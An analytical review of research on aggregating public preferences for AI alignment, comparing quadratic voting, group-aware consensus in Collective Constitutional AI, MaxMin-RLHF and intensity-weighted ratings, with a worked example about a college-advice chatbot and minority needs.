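Both AI experiments ran on Inclusive.AI, a website where participants discuss an AI system's behaviour with a chatbot, then with one another, and then vote on what the system's developer should change. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, two using quadratic voting and two using a simpler rule. Under each rule, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while in the other a fifth of the participants held 80 per cent of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

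### Stereotypes in generated images

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, in *Inclusive.AI*, recruited 183 people from groups that AI developers often overlook, namely people with visual impairments and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The discussion started from a picture by DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, of a nurse helping a chief executive. Participants then voted on how the model should handle requests that don't specify what the people in the picture look like. This is how the average participant divided their tokens:

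| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, 20/80 split | Ranked, equal tokens | Ranked, 20/80 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 16% | 9% | 15% | 11% |
| Use additional information about the user | 16% | 15% | 25% | 28% |
| Track and apply the user's preferences | 32% | 34% | 32% | 30% |
| Add flags or tags to requests | 26% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| Number of people | 26 | 24 | 27 | 25 |

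These figures cover only 102 of the 183 people, and the paper's headings suggest that these 102 are the participants from the Global South. The columns add up to between 84 and 93 per cent, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.

The voting method was associated with how people divided their tokens (p = 0.022). The clearest difference was in the option to use additional information about the user, which got 11 percentage points less under quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues found no significant effect of the token distribution (p = 0.63). When they allowed for an interaction between the two factors, the effect of the voting method was no longer significant (p = 0.107), though they suspect it would be with a larger sample. In a separate analysis of the blind participants, they describe the effect of the token distribution as significant, but its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual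 threshold of 0.05.

Neither of the main results shows what it seems to. People should divide their tokens differently under quadratic voting even if they want exactly the same things. Someone who cares twice as much about one option as about another should spend 80 tokens on the first and 20 on the second, which buys twice as many votes. If one token bought one vote, the same person might put all 100 on the first. A difference in token shares is therefore not a difference in what people wanted, or in which option won. According to the abstract, different configurations led to different winners, but the option to track users' preferences has the largest average share in all four columns. (The actual tallies could still have differed, since they depend on square roots and on who held the most tokens.)

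The lack of an effect from token distribution is even less informative about wealth, because the analysis measured how each person divided their tokens and counted everyone equally. A participant with many tokens and one with few would look identical if both put a third of their tokens on the same option. The test therefore can't show whether the fifth of participants with the most tokens decided the result, which is what a developer worried about wealth would need to know.

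Sharma and colleagues also asked participants to rate the process on five-point scales. Participants rated the voting method 0.39 points fairer under quadratic voting (p = 0.037). They also felt that quadratic voting represented their voice better when it came with equal tokens (p = 0.003 for the interaction). But quadratic voting scored lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy. Ten of the questionnaire's 23 measures were adapted from a project that assesses how democratic whole countries are. One of those ten concerned judicial constraints on the executive, and it is unclear how participants interpreted it for a vote about pictures of nurses. With so many measures, a few results would probably pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

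### Political video

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes the second experiment, in which 114 US residents each received $30. They watched a six-minute clip of a 2020 presidential debate, read GPT-4's account of it, and had 48 hours to vote on how to improve such accounts.

| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, 20/80 split | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, 20/80 split |
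|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Analyse the speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Number of people | 29 | 30 | 27 | 28 |

All four groups gave the most tokens to more specific facts and the second most to the speakers' emotions. The body of the paper treats this agreement between the voting methods as a sign of stable preferences, which fits the figures better than the abstract's claim that voting methods significantly influence outcomes.

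Average satisfaction was 3.89 out of 5 for quadratic voting with equal tokens, 4.17 for quadratic voting with unequal tokens, 3.96 for the simpler rule with equal tokens, and 3.93 for the simpler rule with unequal tokens. Quadratic voting with equal tokens, which should be fairest in theory, scored lowest, though the differences are small. However, participants seem to have been less worried about unexpected outcomes with that combination, and the interaction between voting rule and token distribution was large, at 1.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.002).

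According to the abstract, quadratic voting also strengthened people's sense of political equality, but the figure in the body of the paper is for the effect of giving people equal tokens. Equal tokens raised the rating for political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001), and the effect remained when the analysis included an interaction with the voting method. This makes sense because people notice when someone else has far more tokens. It suggests that a developer who wants participants to feel equal should equalize token budgets before considering how many tokens votes require.

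Some people understood the rule. One participant liked "the square thing" because a person with more tokens would not get proportionally more votes. Republican and independent participants raised concerns about complexity, and some people doubted that developers would act on the result.

The two experiments show that ordinary users can complete a quadratic vote about AI behaviour and mostly don't mind doing so. They provide little evidence about whether the vote produces better decisions. The groups in the tables contain 24 to 30 people, and the most favourable findings are about perceptions. It is also unclear what quadratic voting was compared with, because the first paper calls the simpler rule "ranked" and the second calls it "weighted" in the text and "ranked" in the tables. Ranking options and dividing tokens among them are different tasks, and only dividing tokens lets people show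 how much they care. Neither paper reports retraining a model on the winning option, so it is unknown whether participants would have liked what they voted for.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which people used quadratic voting to choose a model's principles or to label preference data for training. The best evidence on whether it serves minorities with strong preferences comes from outside AI.

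### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested quadratic voting on real political disputes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Participants also divided 100 points among the four according to how much each mattered to them.

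About half of the participants then used quadratic voting, in a version simple enough to need no arithmetic. Each person chose one of four bundles:

| Bundle | Number of votes | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These weights are close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 votes per proposition that a budget of four credits would buy. The other half used storable votes, which give each person one ordinary vote on every proposition plus one bonus vote to use on any of them. To give people a reason to take their choices seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

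Neither rule changed any result. The immigration proposition came closest, losing by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. But we can't tell much about how a rule behaves in general from one small electorate, so Casella and Sanchez used the participants' answers to simulate 10,000 electorates for each rule. Each was the same size as the original sample and was made by drawing people from it at random, allowing repeats.

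They measured welfare by adding up the points of everyone on the winning sides. On their scale, deciding each proposition by a coin toss scores 0 per cent, and always choosing the side with more points scores 100 per cent. For the next table, they pooled all the participants, modelled how people would vote under three assumptions about their behaviour, and averaged the results.

| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
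|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the achievable gain in welfare | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those in which welfare fell | None | 14% | 13% |

This is roughly what supporters of quadratic voting hope for, since minorities win fairly often and usually when that raises welfare. The results were worse when the simulations used the votes that people actually cast. Quadratic voting still captured about two thirds of the welfare that majority rule had missed, but welfare fell in 36 per cent of the electorates in which a minority won. The gains outweighed the losses on average, although none of the differences in average welfare were statistically significant, partly because majority rule already did well on these propositions.

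Participants tended to err by choosing the single red vote too often. Given the points they had assigned, 24 per cent of them should have chosen it, but 40 per cent did. Plumping was therefore common despite the quadratic rule. Casella and Sanchez found that adding compulsory ordinary votes on every proposition improved the results, because it limited the damage from plumping.

In the college-advice chatbot example, the habit would help the poorer students. Suppose 40 per cent of the 80 richer students each picked one issue at random, because they care equally about everything, and put all their credits on it. On the 25-issue ballot, the richer students' votes against mentioning the grant would fall from 160 to about 109, while the poorer students would still cast about 180 in favour. The habit would also help the users who want the chatbot to preach their creed.

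The welfare figures can't show whether one group of Californians had far more to lose on all four propositions, because giving everyone 100 points treats their total stakes as equal, as giving everyone equal credits does. The points also reflect only how important people said each proposition was, and people didn't have to give up anything to say so.

### Does a budget make survey answers more accurate?

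A developer collecting preference data would probably use something more like a survey than an election. In surveys, the usual alternative to quadratic voting is the Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with each statement. Like the graded comparisons in preference data, it lets people give the strongest answer to everything.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn et al., 2017) compared quadratic voting with a seven-point Likert scale in a survey of registered US voters about ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage and banning abortion. One group of 1,095 people used the Likert scale, another of 1,048 had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes, and a third of 1,055 used the Likert scale and then quadratic voting.

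The budget forced people to choose. In the group that used both methods, 13 per cent gave strong answers on at least eight of the ten policies when using the Likert scale, and 7 per cent did so when using quadratic votes. One respondent rated every policy as highly important except sending troops to fight Islamic State, but then spent credits on only three policies: the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay for women. Choices like these are useful to a developer who has to decide which improvements matter most, though they don't mean that the respondent had stopped caring about the other policies.

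Quarfoot and colleagues tested whether the answers meant anything by asking people which issues they wanted more information about so that they could take action. On the Likert scale, people requested information for 42 per cent of their strongest answers in favour of a policy. The average was almost the same for strong quadratic votes in favour, but requests became more common as people bought more votes. The quadratic ballot could therefore distinguish between degrees of strong support that the Likert scale lumped together. Ticking a box for more information is only weak evidence that someone is willing to act, but it does provide a check that isn't another rating.

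Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a better check in *I can show what I really like*. They randomly assigned online workers to answer either a Likert or a quadratic survey about which social causes the government should spend money on. They then entered everybody in a lottery for $35 and asked how much of the prize each person would give to a charity for each cause (Crowd Dynamics Lab, *In a nutshell*, 2022, the team's own summary). The quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than the Likert answers. A second experiment, about which aspects of watching a video mattered most to people, gave the same result. Medium and large budgets of credits worked better than small ones.

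A third experiment tested whether any budget would have produced the same result. Dividing $35 among charities is itself a budgeting task, so it might favour whichever survey method also makes people budget. A budget with a linear price per vote did not do significantly better than the Likert scale, and neither did quadratic prices without a budget. The researchers conclude that both the budget and the quadratic prices are necessary. The evidence for that is preliminary, and failing to detect an improvement doesn't prove there was none, but the experiment counts against the idea that a budget alone explains the result.

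These donations are the closest thing in this literature to a test of whether quadratic votes track intensity. But they test this only within each person, so they don't establish that ten votes from one participant represent as much concern as ten from another.

### Effort and understanding

Quarfoot and colleagues also recorded what quadratic voting demands of people.

| | Likert scale | Quadratic voting |
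|---|---|---|
| People who finished the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Policies on which people revised their answer | 8% | 35% |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The extra half minute is acceptable, though it doesn't include the 90-second introduction. People liked quadratic voting slightly less, and some complained that the limit stopped them from saying how they felt. Completion rates hardly differed, so the unfamiliar method did not make many people quit.

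Quarfoot and colleagues interpret the revisions as a sign of more careful thought. That is probably partly true, since respondents said the budget made them compare issues they had previously considered separately. But anyone who overspent had to remove votes, whether or not they had reconsidered. The software also recorded a revision when a quadratic voter paused for two seconds and then bought another vote on the same policy, so people who voted slowly appeared to revise more.

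Leftover credits caused a subtler problem. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that many were using up their last credits. Someone who casts nine votes on equal pay and four on abortion has spent 97 of their 100 credits. The remaining three can buy one vote on each of three other issues, even if the person doesn't care about them. A developer could mistake such votes in preference data for mild preferences. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest letting people buy fractions of a vote or save unused credits. A developer could also tell people that they don't have to spend every credit.

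A good interface removes some of the difficulty. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, added quadratic and cumulative voting to a website that cities use to let residents choose public projects. They tested only the cumulative version, in which each extra vote takes the same number of points, on 27 students in Switzerland. Three quarters preferred it to ranking the projects, and 68 per cent wanted two separate displays of their remaining points. Yet when asked about voting methods in general, the students leaned towards a simple but less accurate one. Wellings and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to quadratic voting with some extra explanation. That seems optimistic, because in quadratic voting each extra vote takes more points than the last, and people find this the hardest part to grasp.

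None of these studies establishes how well people understand the quadratic rule for spending credits. Participants can finish a ballot, enjoy it and spend every credit but still put too many on one issue, as the Californians did. A developer could test understanding by giving people a practice ballot with stakes it has chosen and checking whether their votes are proportional to those stakes.

### The Colorado legislature

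Starting in 2019, Colorado lawmakers used anonymous quadratic voting to help decide which bills to fund, because the state could not afford them all, as KUNC reported in *Transparency advocates react to judge's ruling halting secret ballot system* (2024). Each member of the House Democratic caucus had the same number of voice credits, according to Gitcoin's guide.

According to Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), RadicalxChange, an outside organisation, emailed each legislator a link to a list of pending bills. When voting closed, it added up the votes, sent the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual ballots. The Public Trust Institute, a conservative group, and David Fornof, a Colorado resident, sued in July 2023, arguing that the public had a right to know how their representatives had voted.

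The legislators replied that the exercise was not a secret ballot because it decided nothing officially. The Colorado Sun reported that the bills still had to go through hearings, debates and votes. On 5 January 2024 the judge, David Goldberg, ruled against the legislators. He found that ranking bills was part of making policy, so the vote counted as a meeting under the state's open meetings law, and that the law forbids secret ballots. He ordered them to stop using the system unless they made it fully transparent.

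Goldberg called quadratic voting a useful tool for a legislature with too many bills and too little time, and lawful if its users follow the open meetings law. Neither side disputed the quality of the rankings, so the case provides no evidence about it. Legislators used the method for several years, which suggests that it is workable, but voting every year gave them much more practice than a member of the public would get from taking part once.

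The legislators had considered anonymity essential, but the court considered it the main fault. Whether a vote on an AI's principles should be secret depends on whom the voters represent. Users who vote on their own behalf have good reason to want a secret ballot, just as they would in an election. If a council votes on behalf of the public, or sets the weights for different groups, the court's reasoning applies much more strongly, because people can't hold a representative to account for a vote they never see. A developer could publish all the users' ballots without names, which would let outsiders check the count and see how much the result depended on a few heavily weighted votes. For a council, the developer would have to publish the names as well.

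## How did the collective-constitution experiments treat minorities, and would intensity weights do better?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked roughly a thousand Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a model on the most widely supported rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes this as possibly one of the first times that members of the public had collectively directed how a language model behaves. Participants could say whether they agreed with a rule but not how much it mattered to them.

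### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

The 1,002 participants were roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family.

The vote took place on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on other people's. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275.

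Polis placed participants who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by its support across both groups, then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Matching the number made the two constitutions easier to compare. The resulting cut-off, 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore doesn't reflect a judgment about how much agreement is enough.

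After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles, which they reworded as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." A model used these instructions to compare pairs of responses, and the chatbot learned from the comparisons. An idea that appears in several principles has more influence on training than one that appears once. The researchers merged duplicates to keep repetition from adding weight. For example, three statements about access for people with disabilities became one principle. Some repetition remained, since at least eight of the 75 principles concern truthfulness.

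The researchers also considered keeping every statement and using those with more consensus more often in training. That would have weighted the principles by agreement, which doesn't measure intensity. They chose to weight all the principles equally, but acknowledged that some probably matter more to people than others.

### Group-aware consensus

The score they used is called group-aware consensus, and its purpose is to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". For a statement $s$ and opinion groups $g$, it is

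$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with the statement. If 95 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.71 and the statement fails. If 86 per cent of both groups agree, the score is 0.74 and it passes. The failed statement could easily be more popular overall. If the first group were four times as large as the second, 91 per cent of all participants would support it.

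The formula doesn't include group size, so a group of 20 people can block a statement as effectively as a group of 980. With the cut-off at 0.723, a statement fails if more than about 28 per cent of either group don't agree, even if everyone in the other group agrees. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups, but 0.73 if there are three and 0.66 if there are four. Dividing people into more groups gives more minorities a veto, but makes every principle harder to pass unless the developer lowers the cut-off.

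The formula includes only the share who agree, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. This handles intensity poorly, since someone who passes may not care.

In the college-advice chatbot example, suppose that all 20 poorer students and 8 of the 80 richer ones want the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, and that the two opinion groups match the two income groups. The score is 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10, far below the cut-off. It would still be 0.10 if the other 72 students had no objection and passed. For the principle to be adopted, 58 richer students would have to vote for it.

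The opposite principle, that the chatbot should leave the grant out, scores 0.90 × 0 = 0. Neither principle becomes part of the constitution, so the chatbot's behavior depends on the rest of its training. If the rest is ordinary customer feedback with equal weights, the chatbot will learn to leave the grant out. A veto protects a minority from new principles that it detests, but it can't secure something the minority badly needs when most other people are opposed or indifferent.

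### What minorities got from the public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* compared two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, including race, religion, disability and economic status. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the other.

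A further test compared the models' answers with US opinion surveys. The public's model matched Americans' views less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which survey respondents seldom do.

Less stereotyping is good for minorities, but it doesn't show that they got the principles they wanted. The researchers didn't break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that the participants spoke for any group. So we can't tell whether low-income participants, for example, had more of their preferred statements rejected than high-income participants did.

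Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's constitution next to the company's own. The public version includes a principle asking for responses that are understanding of disabled people and accessible to them, and nothing in the company's version closely matches it. The researchers suggest that this principle may explain why bias fell especially far on disability. Other people were happy to support this minority need, probably because it would barely inconvenience them and many of them know somebody who would benefit.

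Several more contested statements have no counterpart among the 75 principles. Two of them, from the researchers' opening statements, asked the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and to rectify historical injustices. Others put the common good above individual rights, or individual liberty above collective welfare, and were left out because the groups did not agree on them.

People who had no vote also lost some protection. Four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own constitution are about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. The public constitution has no principle specifically about them, although it covers acceptance of people of different races, religions and economic backgrounds. Intensity weights wouldn't have helped them, because a weight can only increase the influence of people who take part.

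The experiment was also a fairly easy test of how a vote treats minorities, because participants agreed about most statements. Half of the statements had a score of at least 0.70. People can readily support an AI that is honest, polite and helpful when the ballot doesn't mention what anyone would have to give up. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and a minority may win or lose at that point without anybody having voted on the outcome.

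### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also protect minorities by changing what the training algorithm maximises. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin by showing how badly a single reward model can serve a small group. They had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42 per cent, worse than chance, while accuracy for the first rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

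Their alternative fits a separate reward model for each group without being told who belongs to which. The developer decides how many groups there should be. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the groups settle. Chatbot training then aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ R_g(\pi)$$

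where $\pi$ is the chatbot and $R_g$ is the average reward of group $g$, with the usual limit on drift from the starting model. In practice, the algorithm checks at each step which group currently has the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often each group would prefer the trained chatbot's answers to the starting model's, with GPT-4 as the judge.

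| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The 15-point gain over the middle row for the second group overstates what the method achieved. MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the top row is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is 8 points. The algorithm also started with the number of groups fixed at two. The results are encouraging for minorities that a developer has already found, but they are much weaker evidence that the algorithm can find a minority that makes up a tenth of the annotators or less.

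### One profile, four rules

We can now compare the rules on the same 100 students. The stakes are still 1 unit for each richer student and 10 for each poorer one, and 8 of the richer students again want the chatbot to mention the grant. MaxMin-RLHF also requires each group's average well-being without the information, which we assume is 60 for richer students and 30 for poorer ones.

| Rule | Effect of mentioning the grant | Outcome |
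|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 28 votes for, 72 against | Leave it out |
| Summed utility | 208 units gained, 72 lost | Mention it |
| Group-aware consensus | A score of 0.10, with a cut-off of 0.723 | No principle either way |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Worst-off group rises from 30 to 40 | Mention it |

(Quadratic voting with equal voice credits could go either way, depending on how many other issues are on the ballot.)

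Intensity weights are meant to maximize summed utility, and on this profile they clearly do better for the minority than group-aware consensus. They also need no clustering, because each weight is assigned to a person rather than a group.

Adding intensity weights to group-aware consensus would not achieve this if the weights applied only within each group. The poorer students all agree, so their share is 1.00 however strongly they feel. The richer students all care equally, so their share stays at 0.10. The poorer students' tenfold stake can affect the result only if the developer compares it with the richer students' stake, and the product of shares avoids such comparisons between people.

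A developer could instead restrict the veto to strong objections. For example, a group might block a principle only if its members' average rating was below −3 on a scale from −10 to 10. The richer students' average rating of the grant principle would be −0.8, so they couldn't block it, but either group could still block a principle that seriously harmed it. The developer would have to choose the threshold and trust that both groups used the scale the same way.

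MaxMin-RLHF reaches the same result as summed utility only because of the figures of 60 and 30, which preference data doesn't contain. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so a developer could add 100 to every score in one group's reward model without changing its predictions, but this could change which group looks worst off. If the developer sets the score for leaving the grant out at zero for both groups, mentioning the grant scores −0.8 for the richer students and 10 for the poorer students. The richer students are then the worst-off group, so the algorithm leaves the grant out.

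Even with accurate figures for well-being, MaxMin-RLHF does not account for how much the better-off lose. If the information were worth only 0.1 units to each poorer student and annoyed each richer student by 5 units, the chatbot would still mention it, because the poorer students' well-being would rise from 30 to 30.1. The richer students would lose 400 units in total, while the poorer students would gain 2. Someone who thinks the worst off should have absolute priority will accept this, but most people would probably want the size of the gain to matter.

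### Minorities that clustering misses

Group-aware consensus gives a veto only to the groups that the software identifies by clustering participants by their votes on all the statements. A minority with one unusual need and ordinary opinions about everything else will be spread across these groups, so it will have no veto of its own.

Suppose 1,000 participants fall into two opinion groups of 500, each with ten blind members, and vote on the principle that the chatbot should answer with pictures wherever possible. All the blind participants vote against it and everybody else votes for it. The principle scores 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, as high as the highest score in the real experiment, even though it would make the chatbot much less useful to blind people.

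Small minorities are even harder to see because each statement got few votes. Participants in the 2023 experiment voted on only some of the 275 statements, so each statement got at most about 139 votes on average. If 2 per cent of participants were blind, about three blind people would have voted on a typical statement.

Intensity weights don't solve this problem either. If the 980 sighted participants each gained 1 unit from the pictures and the 20 blind participants each lost 10, the totals would be 980 in favour and 200 against. A minority that cares ten times as much as everyone else must be more than about 9 per cent of the population to outweigh a united majority. A minority of 2 per cent would have to care more than 49 times as much, which it can't express on a scale from 1 to 10. Intensity weights are therefore most useful to fairly large minorities, such as the poorer students, who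 are a fifth of the users.

MaxMin-RLHF could protect the blind participants if it gave them their own reward model. But if the developer asked for two groups, the algorithm would most likely group them with the sighted participants whose other choices resembled theirs. For needs like these, a developer will usually do better to recruit people who have them, as the Inclusive.AI researchers did with blind participants, or to let each user choose a format.

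*What are human values* (2024) reports another way for a small group to gain influence. In a trial, 500 Americans discussed three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion, and voted on which values were wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them as experts. About 89 per cent of participants thought the final result fair, even if their own value hadn't come first. This kind of influence depends on others recognising that someone knows more than they do, not on how strongly that person feels. It might work well for the grant, because richer students may change their minds after hearing from someone who couldn't have afforded college without it. It would be less help to a minority whose experience other people don't believe or sympathise with.

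### Minorities with harmful aims

The numbers are the same for the twenty users who want the chatbot to preach their creed to everyone as for the poorer students in the original grant example, so summed utility favours both the preaching and the grant. Group-aware consensus rejects both, because almost nobody outside the minority agrees with either. No rule that uses only these numbers can separate the two cases. Restricting vetoes to strong objections wouldn't help, because the other users would rate the preaching only −1 on average.

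Developers could use MaxMin-RLHF to tell them apart if they knew how well off people were. If the believers had an average well-being of 70 and everybody else 60, preaching would lower the worst-off group's average to 59, so the chatbot wouldn't preach. If the developers used ordinary reward scores instead, the believers could look like the worst-off group simply because the chatbot kept failing to do what they wanted.

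Intensity weights are better than group-aware consensus at stopping a very small minority from vetoing a protection that other people rely on. The public constitution contains a principle against racist and sexist responses. If Polis had identified a small third group in which only 40 per cent agreed with this principle, its group-aware consensus score would have been at most 0.40 and it would have failed, even if that group were 5 per cent of the participants. Under intensity weights, a minority of that size would have to care more than 19 times as much as everyone else to block the principle. Group-aware consensus is still better at stopping a fanatical minority from imposing its views.

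In the 2023 experiment, moderators removed hateful and offensive statements before the vote, as a first defence against harmful aims. A process with intensity weights would need this moderation even more, but it also gives moderators power over what a minority can ask for. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. That was a practical judgment, but a less careful or less well-meaning moderator could easily dismiss an unfamiliar need as irrelevant.

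### A constitution for each community

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* lets a small group have its own model, so the group doesn't need to outvote anybody. Members propose principles, vote on them through Polis, and keep those with high group-aware consensus. An existing language model then checks and revises its drafts against the resulting constitution before it answers. The votes again record whether members agree with a principle, but not how strongly.

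One of the communities was the Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members pointed out that therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear, so the standard advice to talk to a professional may put a former prisoner at risk. Their constitution told the model to recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. That principle would have been unlikely to emerge from a vote of 1,002 ordinary Americans, because few of them would have known why it mattered. Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian influencers also wrote constitutions for their own circumstances.

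Members of these communities then made little use of the chatbots. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, people using a personal chatbot can already get most of what they want by asking for it, so collective rules are more useful for systems that people can't control individually, such as a hospital's triage tool or a school district's AI tutor. Separate models are no longer an easy solution in those settings because everyone is subject to the same rules, so a minority again depends on how the developer combines the votes.

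### Principles inferred from preference data

Some researchers derive principles from existing preference data instead of holding a vote. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce people's choices between responses. It measures success as the percentage of choices the model reproduces, so every choice counts equally.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, call their version Grounded Constitutional AI. It draws half its principles from the reasons that annotators gave for their choices, and half from survey answers about how AI should behave in general. For the first half, a principle's score is

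$$\frac{\text{choices it predicts correctly}}{\text{choices it is relevant to} + 9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator keeps out principles that hardly ever apply, but it also lowers the scores of principles that address rare needs. A principle about mentioning financial aid that was relevant to three choices and right about all of them would score 0.25, while a principle about tone that was right about 70 of 100 choices would score 0.64.

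The survey answers partly make up for this, because they include concerns that seldom arise in everyday use. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the survey answers but only 0.7 per cent of the annotators' reasons. Bell and colleagues group these answers with a method designed to keep different sets of values represented, but then select the principles whose source statements are most alike. They treat this similarity as a rough sign of consensus, but it doesn't measure how much the people who wrote the statements care. Some of the annotators' reasons do express intensity, such as a remark that one response is "slightly better", but this doesn't affect the score. Bell and colleagues warn developers not to treat any of these scores as evidence of public support, and say that the people affected should approve a constitution before anyone uses it.

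*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to stage debates between invented characters about why someone might have preferred one piece of creative writing to another. It derives principles from the arguments and tests how well those principles predict the recorded preferences. The debates supply a wider range of possible reasons than a single explanation would. Despite the title, no members of the public take part, and the underlying labels record only which piece was preferred.

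### The project that recorded intensity

OpenAI has come closest to testing intensity weights on public input. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts on contested subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

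OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some and rejected or postponed others. It focused on preferences that the participants shared and left disagreements among them to future research, so a minority with an unusual need would have had little effect on this first round of changes, whatever weights OpenAI had used. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment.

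The same participants also supplied intensities, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released as a dataset in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria that a response might meet, and could add their own. Ratings ran from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the response should meet or avoid the criterion, and the size showed how much the participant cared.

In the full version of the dataset, a response's score is the sum of the contributions from each criterion $k$ that it meets, divided by the highest possible total:

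$$\text{contribution of criterion } k = \bar{w}_k \cdot n_k^{1/4}$$

Here $\bar{w}_k$ is the average rating and $n_k$ is the number of people who gave one. Because of the fourth root, the number of raters counts for much less than the intensity of their ratings. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, as does one that 16 people rated 5 on average. If all 100 students rated "mentions the Pell Grant" according to their stakes, the average would be 1.36 and the contribution 4.3, so a response that mentioned the grant would score higher than an otherwise identical one that didn't.

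Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four criteria per prompt that have high average ratings and don't conflict. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets, with each weighted equally. The grant criterion, with its low average of 1.36, would probably be replaced by one such as "gives the correct deadlines", which every student might rate 5. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

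The short version does keep some concerns about disadvantaged people. For a question about universal basic income, it says that the response shouldn't imply that poorer people are lazy. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it keeps the point about the effect on gender equality but drops a request to explain the relevant Islamic context.

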